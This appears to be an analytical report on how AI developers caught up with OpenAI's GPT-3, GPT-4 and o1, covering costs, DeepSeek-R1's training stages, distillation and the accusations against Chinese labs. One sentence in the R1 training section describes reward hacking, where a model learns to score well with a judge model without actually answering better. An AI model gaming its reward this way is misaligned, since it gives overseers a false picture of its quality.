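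Luan led engineering at OpenAI and later helped to run Google Brain. He recalled worrying every day during the work on GPT-3 that Google would finish first, because it had the chips, the inventors of the transformer and Noam Shazeer, who was already talking about models with a trillion parameters. But Google Brain gave researchers credits to buy computing time in an internal market, so anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to give up their own work. Luan thinks Google would have beaten OpenAI easily if it had given Shazeer half of its chips.

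Rethink Priorities concludes instead that Google and DeepMind had the engineers, data and compute, but did not realise how useful a model like GPT-3 would be or how predictably models improve with size. Shazeer apparently did realise this, so both accounts could be true if Google's researchers had the idea but the people who controlled its chips were not convinced. Luan was explaining his own team's success, but he had also seen the problem from inside Google.

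OpenAI's willingness to spend probably brought GPT-3 forward by about a year. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier estimates that GPT-3 appeared 11 months earlier than experts would have expected. This figure is a weighted average of the results of three rough methods, whose expected dates ranged from July 2020 to June 2022.

### How long rivals took to match GPT-3 and GPT-4

The table lists some of the developers that matched OpenAI's GPT-3 (published in May 2020) and GPT-4 (released in March 2023). It compares the early models on MMLU, and later ones on Epoch AI's index and a composite of four tests from *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis.

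| Target | Follower | Date | Parameters | Months after target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Gopher (DeepMind) | December 2020 | 280 billion | 7 | 60.0% on MMLU, compared with 43.9% |
| GPT-3 | Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | October 2021 | 530 billion | 16 | 76.6% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, compared with 76.2% |
| GPT-3 | Chinchilla (DeepMind) | March 2022 | 70 billion | 22 | 67.6% on MMLU, compared with 43.9% |
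| GPT-3 | OPT-175B (Meta) | May 2022 | 175 billion | 23 | About 2% less accurate on average over 14 tests |
| GPT-3 | GLM-130B (Tsinghua University and Zhipu) | August 2022 | 130 billion | 26 | Probably better, in Rethink Priorities' judgement |
| GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | March 2024 | Undisclosed | 11½ | About 0.3 points higher on Epoch AI's index, which dates the model to 29 February |
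| GPT-4 | DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | About 670 billion | 21 | 94.1 on Cloutier and colleagues' composite, compared with 95.5 for GPT-4o |

DeepMind finished Gopher, which scored higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, in December 2020, within seven months of GPT-3's release. It did not publish Gopher for a year, so few people outside the company could have known about it. According to Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind researcher whom Cottier quotes, people who worked on Gopher had started scaling up models before GPT-3 came out, but GPT-3 gave the work an organisational push. Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up Google and DeepMind by six months, though he thinks anything from one to 18 months is plausible.

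Meta released OPT-175B 23 months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Producing the model took only 78 days, including 33 days of training, and the release came about four months after training ended. Meta therefore started about 16 months after GPT-3 was published. A long delay can mean that a company decided late, even if copying was fairly quick.

The GPT-4 rows depend more on which test is used. Cloutier and colleagues compare DeepSeek V3 with GPT-4o, a later model that they say OpenAI built to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4 rather than smarter. On Epoch AI's index, a Chinese model had already passed the original GPT-4 in May 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released that July, scored 86 on the SemiAnalysis composite, well above GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.7 but below GPT-4o. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and xAI's Grok-2 also roughly matched GPT-4 in 2024.

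OpenAI led for longer with GPT-4 than with GPT-3, even though rivals had learned from GPT-3 that scaling worked. One likely reason is that OpenAI had published details of GPT-3's architecture and training but did not reveal GPT-4's size or how it was trained. But GPT-4 was also harder and more expensive to match, and the dates alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

### The rising cost of entry

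Compute was the main obstacle for developers that tried to build a model like GPT-3, followed by expertise, according to Rethink Priorities. It estimates that compute cost 16 times as much as salaries for the average project. It was 85% confident that only companies that focused on machine learning and had more than $10 million, or partnerships that included such a company, built publicly known equivalents in the first two years after GPT-3.

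EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to replicate GPT-3 but produced a model with only 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Even this model depended on free chips from the cloud company CoreWeave. BigScience, an open research project, trained a model as large as GPT-3, called BLOOM, but relied on €3 million of support from French research agencies.

Matching GPT-3 soon became much cheaper. OPT-175B cost Meta an estimated $6 million in compute, about an eighth of what GPT-3 cost OpenAI. Newer Nvidia chips were up to six times more efficient, and Meta could use Megatron-LM, Nvidia's free software for training very large models.

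Money could also partly make up for a lack of skill. Rethink Priorities estimates that only the top three to seven laboratories had the staff and hardware to replicate GPT-3 with about $2 million for compute. With about $10 million, a developer could afford more mistakes and would need only about four people who together had two years' experience training large models.

Reaching the frontier, however, became more expensive. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and Epoch AI speculatively estimates that o1, released four years later, took over 100 times as much. A company that raised enough money to copy last year's best model could therefore fall further behind the current one.

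### Who survived from the class of 2021–2023

Six of the ten developers working at the largest scale in 2026 began between 2021 and 2023, which suggests that scaling did not simply favour established companies. The table compares these six with three well-known startups from the same years that stopped competing.

| Developer | Founded | Main backers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | Amazon, Google and others | Among the leaders in 2026 |
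| MiniMax | 2021 | Alibaba, Tencent and others | Still competing |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | The hedge fund High-Flyer | Still competing |
| Moonshot | 2023 | Alibaba and others | Still competing |
| Mistral | 2023 | Venture investors, later the chip-equipment maker ASML | Still competing |
| xAI | 2023 | Elon Musk and outside investors | Now part of SpaceX, still competing |
| Character.AI | 2021 | Venture investors | Google hired its founders in 2024 |
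| Inflection | 2022 | Microsoft, Nvidia and others | Microsoft hired two founders and most staff in 2024 |
| Adept | 2022 | Venture investors | Amazon hired Luan and other staff in 2024 |

Three of these companies gave up within about five months of each other, and their key people went to companies with far more chips. Adept was one of them, even though it claimed in January 2024 that its Fuyu Heavy was the third most capable model that could process both text and images, behind two models 10 to 20 times larger. Luan told Latent Space soon afterwards that the largest companies were spending so much on general models that companies selling only such models would struggle. He thought Adept was safer because it focused on software that could operate a computer, but Amazon hired him that June.

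The survivors generally had access to much more money, often from a company that owned data centres. Inflection also had rich backers, so money alone was not enough. The list also leaves out dozens of less famous startups and covers both American and Chinese companies, which had different investors and different access to chips.

Scaling helped OpenAI, which had been small, overtake Google, and it allowed Anthropic to compete. But it largely shut out universities and volunteer groups, which could not pay for the compute. Microsoft, Google and Amazon benefited no matter which developer led, because they supplied chips to the new companies, owned shares in them or hired their staff.

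The six companies that survived entered when building a model like GPT-3 cost tens of millions of dollars or less. Two startups founded later, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, each raised about $2 billion within a year, and even that may be too little to compete at the frontier. The earlier group's success is therefore weaker evidence that a new company could do the same now.

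## Reasoning models: how rivals matched OpenAI's o1

Scaling was making it more expensive to reach the frontier, but a new training method briefly lowered the cost. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a model of similar ability four months later, whereas rivals had needed nearly a year to beat GPT-4.

### How a reasoning model learns

To train a reasoning model, a developer gives a pretrained model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with numerical answers or programming tasks with tests. The model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before answering, but the program checks only the answer.

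Most developers have disclosed little about how they do this, but DeepSeek published its method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, describes an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and each attempt earns a reward *r*. The algorithm then compares the attempt with the rest of its group:

*A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation.

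Training makes attempts with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an *A* of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. GRPO also penalises large changes to the model, because attempts by the current version don't reliably show how a very different version would behave.

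If all 16 attempts fail, they earn the same reward and the algorithm learns nothing. The starting model therefore has to succeed sometimes. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will get at least one of 16 attempts right about 15% of the time, while a model with a 15% chance will do so about 93% of the time.

A reasoning model also uses more compute when it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports results on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. o1 solved 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000.

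### What OpenAI disclosed and withheld

OpenAI announced o1 and released an early version, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. It disclosed that it had trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought. It also published charts showing o1's score rising smoothly with more training and more time spent on each answer.

The o1 announcement left out the model's size, the learning algorithm, the problems used in training and the amount of compute. OpenAI also hid the raw chains of thought from users and showed them a summary instead. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to monitor chains that had not been trained to please anyone.

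DeepSeek later used about 600,000 examples of reasoning in one of R1's training stages. According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, this stage shows that a limited number of examples can turn an ordinary model into a competent reasoner, which may be why OpenAI kept its own examples secret from competitors.

### The first followers

The table gives the scores of the early reasoning models on Epoch AI's index, from its September 2026 data.

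| Model | Developer | Release | Months after o1-preview | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 0 | 135.8 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 3 | 142.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 4 | 139.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January version) | Google | 21 January 2025 | 4 | 136.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 5½ | 141.8 |
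| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 31 March 2025 | 6½ | 144.6 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 7 | 147.1 |

R1 beat o1-preview, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first rival model to beat the full o1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, scored less than a point below o1, well within the uncertainty of the scores.

R1 and o1 were close on individual tests too. With one attempt per problem, R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME and o1 scored 74.4%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and o1 scored 77.3%. DeepSeek reported results for both models on 11 tests, and o1 scored higher on six. Epoch AI thought o1 was probably a little better overall, since developers tend to publish results that favor their own models.

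Release dates give only a rough idea of how long copying took. OpenAI had worked on the techniques for years, so rivals' first working versions came much more than four months after OpenAI's. But rivals may have had working versions before they released any. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports a word-of-mouth claim that Anthropic had reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks thought in early 2025 that almost every major laboratory had an internal model as good as o1. Nobody has confirmed either claim.

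### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model it released in December 2024. Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model on examples written or chosen by people before using reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this stage for R1-Zero, an experimental model, because it suspected that human examples would limit the ways of reasoning the model could find.

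R1-Zero earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its working and answer in the right format. Training lasted 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches, though nobody had shown it how.

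R1-Zero was hard to use because it mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and often failed to follow instructions. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages, alternating between fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning. The scores are percentages on the AIME and on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions.

| Model | Training | AIME | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning alone | 77.9 | 46.6 |
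| R1, stage 1 | Fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning | 59.0 | 71.7 |
| R1, stage 2 | Reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language | 74.0 | 72.0 |
| R1, stage 3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, most of them the best answers from stage 2 | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| R1, final | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general tasks, with rewards for helpfulness and safety | 79.8 | 83.3 |

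Making the model easier to use lowered its score on a Chinese mathematics olympiad from 88.1% for R1-Zero to 78.8% for the final R1. R1-Zero also scored higher on GPQA Diamond.

In the last stage, DeepSeek had to reward qualities that no simple program can check, so it trained other models to judge them. Because a model can learn to score well with such a judge without giving better answers, a problem called reward hacking, DeepSeek used these rewards only for the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey later updated to include R1, DeepSeek could use them only because the earlier stages had already made the model's reasoning solid.

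Guo and colleagues consider reinforcement learning unsolved for tasks whose results can't be reliably checked, such as writing. They also used little reinforcement learning for software engineering because each attempt took too long to test, so R1 was not much better than V3 at software engineering.

### What R1 cost and what the method was worth

Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including pretraining its base model, V3. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $5.3 million of computing time. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning took another 6 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million.

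Epoch AI's reinforcement learning figure for R1 is probably too high. It assumed about 65,000 attempts per training step, based on DeepSeek's earlier work, but Guo and colleagues later reported 512. *DeepSeek R1*, an unofficial summary of their cost table, puts the total cost of training after V3 at about $294,000. The correction hardly changes Epoch AI's overall estimate for R1, because most of the compute went into pretraining V3.

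The speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for o1 is based on the assumption that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for reasoning training. The tenfold difference between o1 and R1 therefore comes mostly from the compute used to train GPT-4o and V3, and it is weak evidence of which company did the reasoning training more efficiently.

Both estimates also leave out experiments, which OpenAI needed to discover which methods worked. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* guesses that OpenAI spent hundreds of millions of dollars on o1 in total, and cites an estimate that DeepSeek spent at most about $10 million developing R1 after V3.

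In 2025 Epoch AI also estimated how much extra pretraining compute would match the gains from the new method. It fitted a curve of test scores against pretraining compute for OpenAI's ordinary models, then used it to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, this was about nine times the compute used for GPT-4o. Across three tests and several pairs of models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

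The calculation assumes that o1 is GPT-4o with reasoning training added, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the same kind of upgrade. It also counts gains from using more computation per answer as gains from the method. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking, and Epoch AI attributes roughly half of its gain to this longer thinking.

The gain was also uneven. About 10% of the tests Epoch AI examined showed no improvement, and reasoning models had little advantage at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. Tenfold is therefore a reasonable figure for mathematics and science questions but too high for some other tasks. Epoch AI still thinks the gain was plausibly larger than the transformer's, at least on the tests it used.

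OpenAI had the method first, so this gain alone cannot explain how DeepSeek drew level with less compute.

### Why matching was quick

Rivals matched o1 mainly because the new method worked on models they already had. DeepSeek released R1 less than four weeks after V3. Epoch AI thinks that building a strong and cheap base model such as V3 was most of the difficulty. V3 scored 133.1 on Epoch's index, about four points higher than GPT-4o. As the GRPO example shows, the base model matters because a weak one seldom solves a hard problem and so gives the algorithm little to learn from.

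Reasoning training was also cheap at first. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that companies had reached a temporary "crossover point" at which several could produce good reasoning models if they started from a strong pretrained model. He thought spending $1 million instead of $100,000 on reinforcement learning was enough for huge gains.

Several rivals were already working on the idea behind o1. DeepSeek had introduced its GRPO training method in a paper earlier in 2024, and Cloutier and colleagues write that by the middle of that year every major laboratory was publishing research on using more compute when a model answers. Part of what looks like copying was therefore rivals' independent work on an idea that OpenAI was first to turn into a finished model.

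OpenAI's announcement then proved that the idea worked. Hendrycks thinks this proof was the main reason rivals caught up, because it led companies to form teams to reproduce the result. He adds that implementation details leaked through conversations in San Francisco, so rivals knew which approaches to avoid. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in December 2024 that "it is (relatively) easy to copy something that you know works".

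Second Thoughts asks why nobody else had released a reasoning model earlier if adding reasoning to a strong model was so easy. Hendrycks would answer that it was easy only for developers that knew what to do. Before September 2024, a developer that put its best researchers on reinforcement learning risked losing a year, while afterwards it risked a few months and a few million dollars. Similarly, the publication of GPT-3 encouraged Google and DeepMind to scale up work they had already begun.

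A strong motive and plenty of compute were not enough for Meta to keep up. In January 2025, it set up several teams to study DeepSeek's models. Llama 4 Maverick, released that April, still scored only 133.0 on Epoch AI's index, lower than o1-preview had scored seven months earlier. Meta's next model on the index came out a year later. In an anonymous post, an alleged employee blamed the size of Meta's AI division and the number of people who had joined it for the prestige.

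### Who stayed level as reinforcement learning grew expensive

Reasoning training did not stay cheap for long. OpenAI used ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1, and released o3 only four months after o1. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* calculated in 2025 that if reasoning training kept growing at that rate, it would use as much compute as the largest training runs by about 2026. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. Amodei wrote that companies were working to raise their spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. Developers seldom publish these costs, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the industry followed that path.

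If Amodei was right, developers with little compute should have come close to the best model in early 2025 and then fallen back. As a test, the table shows by how many points the best model from each of seven developers trailed the best model from any developer. All seven had a model on Epoch AI's index before o1.

| Developer | Just before o1-preview | 31 March 2025 | Mid-August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
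| Anthropic | In front | 2.8 | In front |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Google | 2.8 | In front | 5.4 |
| Alibaba | 4.7 | 11.2 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek | 5.4 | 4.9 | 7.3 |
| Meta | 1.0 | 15.7 | 7.3 |
| Mistral | 2.5 | 15.9 | 20.0 |

The five developers other than Meta and Mistral finished in the order they started. That looks much more like entrenchment than a reset, although the differences in the first column are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Meta and Mistral had been close to the leaders but fell behind because they were slow to release strong reasoning models. Meta later recovered about half of the ground it had lost by March 2025, but Mistral, a much smaller company, fell further behind.

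DeepSeek's gap to the frontier grew from 5.4 points before o1 to 7.3 points in 2026, but because the frontier has moved faster since o1, the gap shrank from about 11 months of progress to about six.

DeepSeek fell further behind after R1, however. When R1 came out, the first model to beat its score was only a month old. The equivalent lag was eight and a half months for V4 Pro, released in April 2026, and six months for the version released that August. The one-month figure understates R1's lag, because OpenAI had published o1's scores in September 2024 and had already announced o3. Even counting from September, though, R1 was only four months behind.

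This fits Amodei's prediction, but compute cannot be the whole explanation. Two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and Alibaba, had overtaken DeepSeek by August 2026. Moonshot had no model on the index before July 2025.

Cloutier and colleagues offer evidence that followers are catching up faster. They measured how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each era on tests typical of that era. Open-weight models matched o1 after 8.5 months, when DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025. In the later era of agents, which use a computer to carry out long tasks, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 in six months.

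These times measure how long rivals took to reach a fixed target. By the time DeepSeek's updated R1 matched o1, OpenAI's o3 had been out for six weeks. Followers can therefore match each new kind of model sooner and still remain months behind the best one. The open-weight developer that caught up also changed from one era to the next.

Anthropic may have gained the most from the new method by 2026. Its first reasoning model came out a month after DeepSeek's and did not take first place on the index. According to Cloutier and colleagues, Anthropic made Claude the most popular coding agent while OpenAI and Google competed for the best scores on reasoning tests. Programming suits reinforcement learning because tests can check the code, and customers will pay a great deal for it. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annual recurring revenue since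 it made its programming tool, Claude Code, generally available in May 2025. By contrast, they say almost nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work.

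## How new methods pass between developers

DeepSeek came close to o1 in four months, although OpenAI had published almost nothing about how it trained the model. Knowledge of a method can reach rivals through papers and open weights, through the bare news that an idea works, or through researchers who change employers. Rivals can also train their models on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation.

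### Published methods and open weights

When a developer publishes a method, its rivals learn which design worked and can skip most of the search. OpenAI built its first GPT on the transformer within a year of Google's paper introducing it. DeepSeek's papers on GRPO gave other developers a working method for training reasoning models while OpenAI kept its own method secret.

Open weights let outsiders study the finished model but not the training data or the failed experiments. Releasing them can also push competitors to do the same. After DeepSeek released R1, Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models with ERNIE 4.5, and Epoch AI reports that Baidu cited DeepSeek as one reason.

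Publication helps a follower catch up with the developer that made the discovery. It does less to close the follower's gap with other large developers, because they read the same papers and have more chips to apply the methods.

### The news that something works

o1 encouraged rivals, an example of what Epoch AI calls a "four minute mile" effect. The name refers to the barrier that Roger Bannister broke in 1954 and that other runners broke soon after him.

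The best-documented example is AlphaFold 2. At the end of 2020, DeepMind showed that the system could predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins far better than earlier methods. Outsiders knew that it applied attention to sets of related protein sequences and that one network produced the structure directly. They did not know the detailed architecture, loss functions or training techniques until DeepMind published them on 15 July 2021.

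On the same day, a small academic team published its own system, RoseTTAFold, which had taken seven months to build. It scored about 80% on a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used roughly half as much training compute, but guesses that AlphaFold 2 was still the more efficient design. The outline was therefore enough to reach most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy, and the missing details probably account for much of the remaining gap.

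News of a success mainly helps developers that could nearly have done the work themselves. The RoseTTAFold team were experts in protein structure, and the companies that quickly matched o1 already had strong base models.

Epoch AI doubts that such spillovers can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. It cites an economic study which found that a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. Market value is a poor stand-in for a model's ability, so this only hints at the size of the effect. Epoch AI also points out that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which they would not need to do if they could learn everything they wanted to know by copying.

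### Large developers copy small ones

Suppose a small developer has one unit of compute and a large one has ten. The small developer catches up by discovering a method that multiplies effective compute by ten, which is about what Epoch AI estimates reasoning training did on hard tests. Once the large developer copies the method, it has 100 units of effective compute to the small developer's ten, and the original ratio returns. With only a fivefold gain, the small developer would never have caught up.

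A small developer that discovers a new method therefore has only until rivals copy it to turn it into something more lasting, such as customers or enough investment to buy chips. An open release shortens that time. Since most open-weight models are Chinese, American developers can learn from their Chinese rivals more easily than the reverse.

Epoch AI notes that large developers still follow the academic literature and that researchers move from universities to companies with more compute. Meta studied DeepSeek's models but still released a weak model, Llama 4, so access to a rival's method does not guarantee that a developer will use it well.

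### Training on a rival's answers

Strictly speaking, distillation means training a "student" model on the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" assigns to every possible next token. If the teacher gives "road" 60% and "street" 35%, the student learns that both words fit. A rival using a commercial service usually sees only the words the teacher produces. It can still train a model on those answers, and the industry now calls this distillation too.

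DeepSeek tried this with its own model. It fine-tuned several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on about 800,000 examples of reasoning, totaling roughly 4 billion tokens. The table gives their percentage scores on the AIME, on MATH (an easier set of competition problems), and on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Parameter counts include only the parameters the model uses for each token.

| Model | Parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
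|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest student kept 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% of its score on the AIME. On GPQA Diamond, which offers four answers to each question, it did little better than guessing. Even the largest student scored nine points below R1 on it, perhaps because R1 has about 670 billion parameters in total and can store more knowledge. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

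Distillation saves more compute on some tasks than on others. Without it, a developer would need several times more pretraining compute to match the distilled Qwen models on GPQA Diamond, and at least hundreds of times more to match them on MATH. Epoch AI suspects that such large and uneven savings reflect the tests more than general ability, so it also looked for cases in which a model kept about 95% of its performance across many tests.

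Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI distills its "mini" models from larger ones, and they plausibly have several times fewer parameters. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the small models do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

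From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut compute needs several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold. A fivefold saving would shrink a tenfold compute disadvantage to twofold for a follower that only wanted to match a level the leader had already reached.

Distillation cannot replace the rest of training. The 4 billion tokens DeepSeek used for it are a tiny fraction of what pretraining requires, and training on them works only if the model already has most of its knowledge. Epoch AI also cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who argues that a model needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of tasks.

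Distillation favours followers more clearly than any other way of copying, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. For the same reason, it is a poor way to get ahead. A developer that catches up this way must find the next improvement itself, though being close to the leader makes that easier.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in China. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* extended the accusation to seven developers. The table shows how many exchanges Anthropic attributed to each.

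| Developer | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
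| SenseTime | Not named | No count |

Lambert suggests that each exchange might contain around 10,000 tokens. MiniMax's ten million exchanges would then total 100 billion tokens, 25 times the amount used to distil R1, and he thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total only 1.5 billion tokens, so the February figures were weak evidence that DeepSeek depended on Claude, but its July figure is far higher.

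Anthropic also says it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Followers can therefore start collecting training data from a leader's latest model almost at once, though they still need time to train on it.

Anthropic says it traced the accounts through records such as IP addresses and request metadata, and is highly confident in the result. Outsiders cannot check most of that evidence. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it has long supported American export controls on chips, which it says the findings justify.

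None of the three accused companies had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. OpenAI had sent Congress a similar complaint earlier that month, and Liu (2026) reported in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* that DeepSeek had not commented on that complaint either.

In September the FBI and two other American security agencies made the accusation official. They called distillation "the critical core" of these companies' development, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reported that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu did not immediately respond.

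China's commerce ministry responded that the claims were baseless, that distillation was a common practice, and that American developers had themselves disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry's point about common practice does not address the charge that fraudulent accounts were used.

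"Critical core" overstates the evidence on distillation. R1-Zero learned to reason by reinforcement learning without any examples, and OpenAI hid o1's chains of thought, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied them. DeepSeek's base model may still have learned something from OpenAI's outputs. Epoch AI mentions an analysis of characteristic words suggesting that DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's outputs to Google Gemini's, but is unsure how much weight to give such evidence.

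The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to establish what distillation contributed. White House official Michael Kratsios said in July that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop it. The Insider's Russian-language article *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. Researchers quoted by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, said there was no evidence for the US claim, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

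A model might call itself Claude because it trained on Claude's answers, but it could also have picked up the habit from conversations posted online. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, five weeks before Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, and American export controls kept almost everyone from using Fable for part of that time. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers late in training, but it could hardly have built a model of 2.8 trillion parameters from them that quickly. The campaign that Anthropic describes in its September report mostly involved its older Opus models.

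### Hiring the people who know

Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed and which details mattered. California companies can do little to prevent this, because state law makes most non-compete agreements unenforceable. Researchers often move from the largest developers to smaller ones, for example from OpenAI to Mistral, and this helps followers.

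Researchers also move to the largest developers, which can pay more. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for the cost of living, pay at OpenAI and Anthropic is still about twice as high.

Sequoia Capital argued in *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* that talent had replaced compute as the main bottleneck by mid-2025. Pay packages for the most sought-after researchers had reached tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Unlike athletes, these researchers had no long contracts, so a rival could hire them at any time. Sequoia has invested in Safe Superintelligence, one of the new laboratories whose case depends on that argument.

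Meta tested the idea on the largest scale. In June 2025, after the disappointing release of Llama 4, it paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new lab. Meta then recruited researchers from its main rivals and appointed Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, as the lab's chief scientist.

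Meta then regained about half of the ground it had lost on Epoch AI's index, but by August 2026 it was only level with DeepSeek, which has far less compute and pays much lower salaries. Meta also spent heavily on data centres over the same period, so it is unclear how much of the recovery came from the new staff. At most, the hiring campaign brought a very rich company that had fallen behind back to a middling position in about a year.

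### Laboratories founded on a different method

Some researchers have used the demand for their skills to start companies instead. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and said late that year that "pre-training as we know it will end". Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines in early 2025. Each company raised about $2 billion in a single round that year. Safe Superintelligence uses Google's chips, and Nvidia invested in Thinking Machines.

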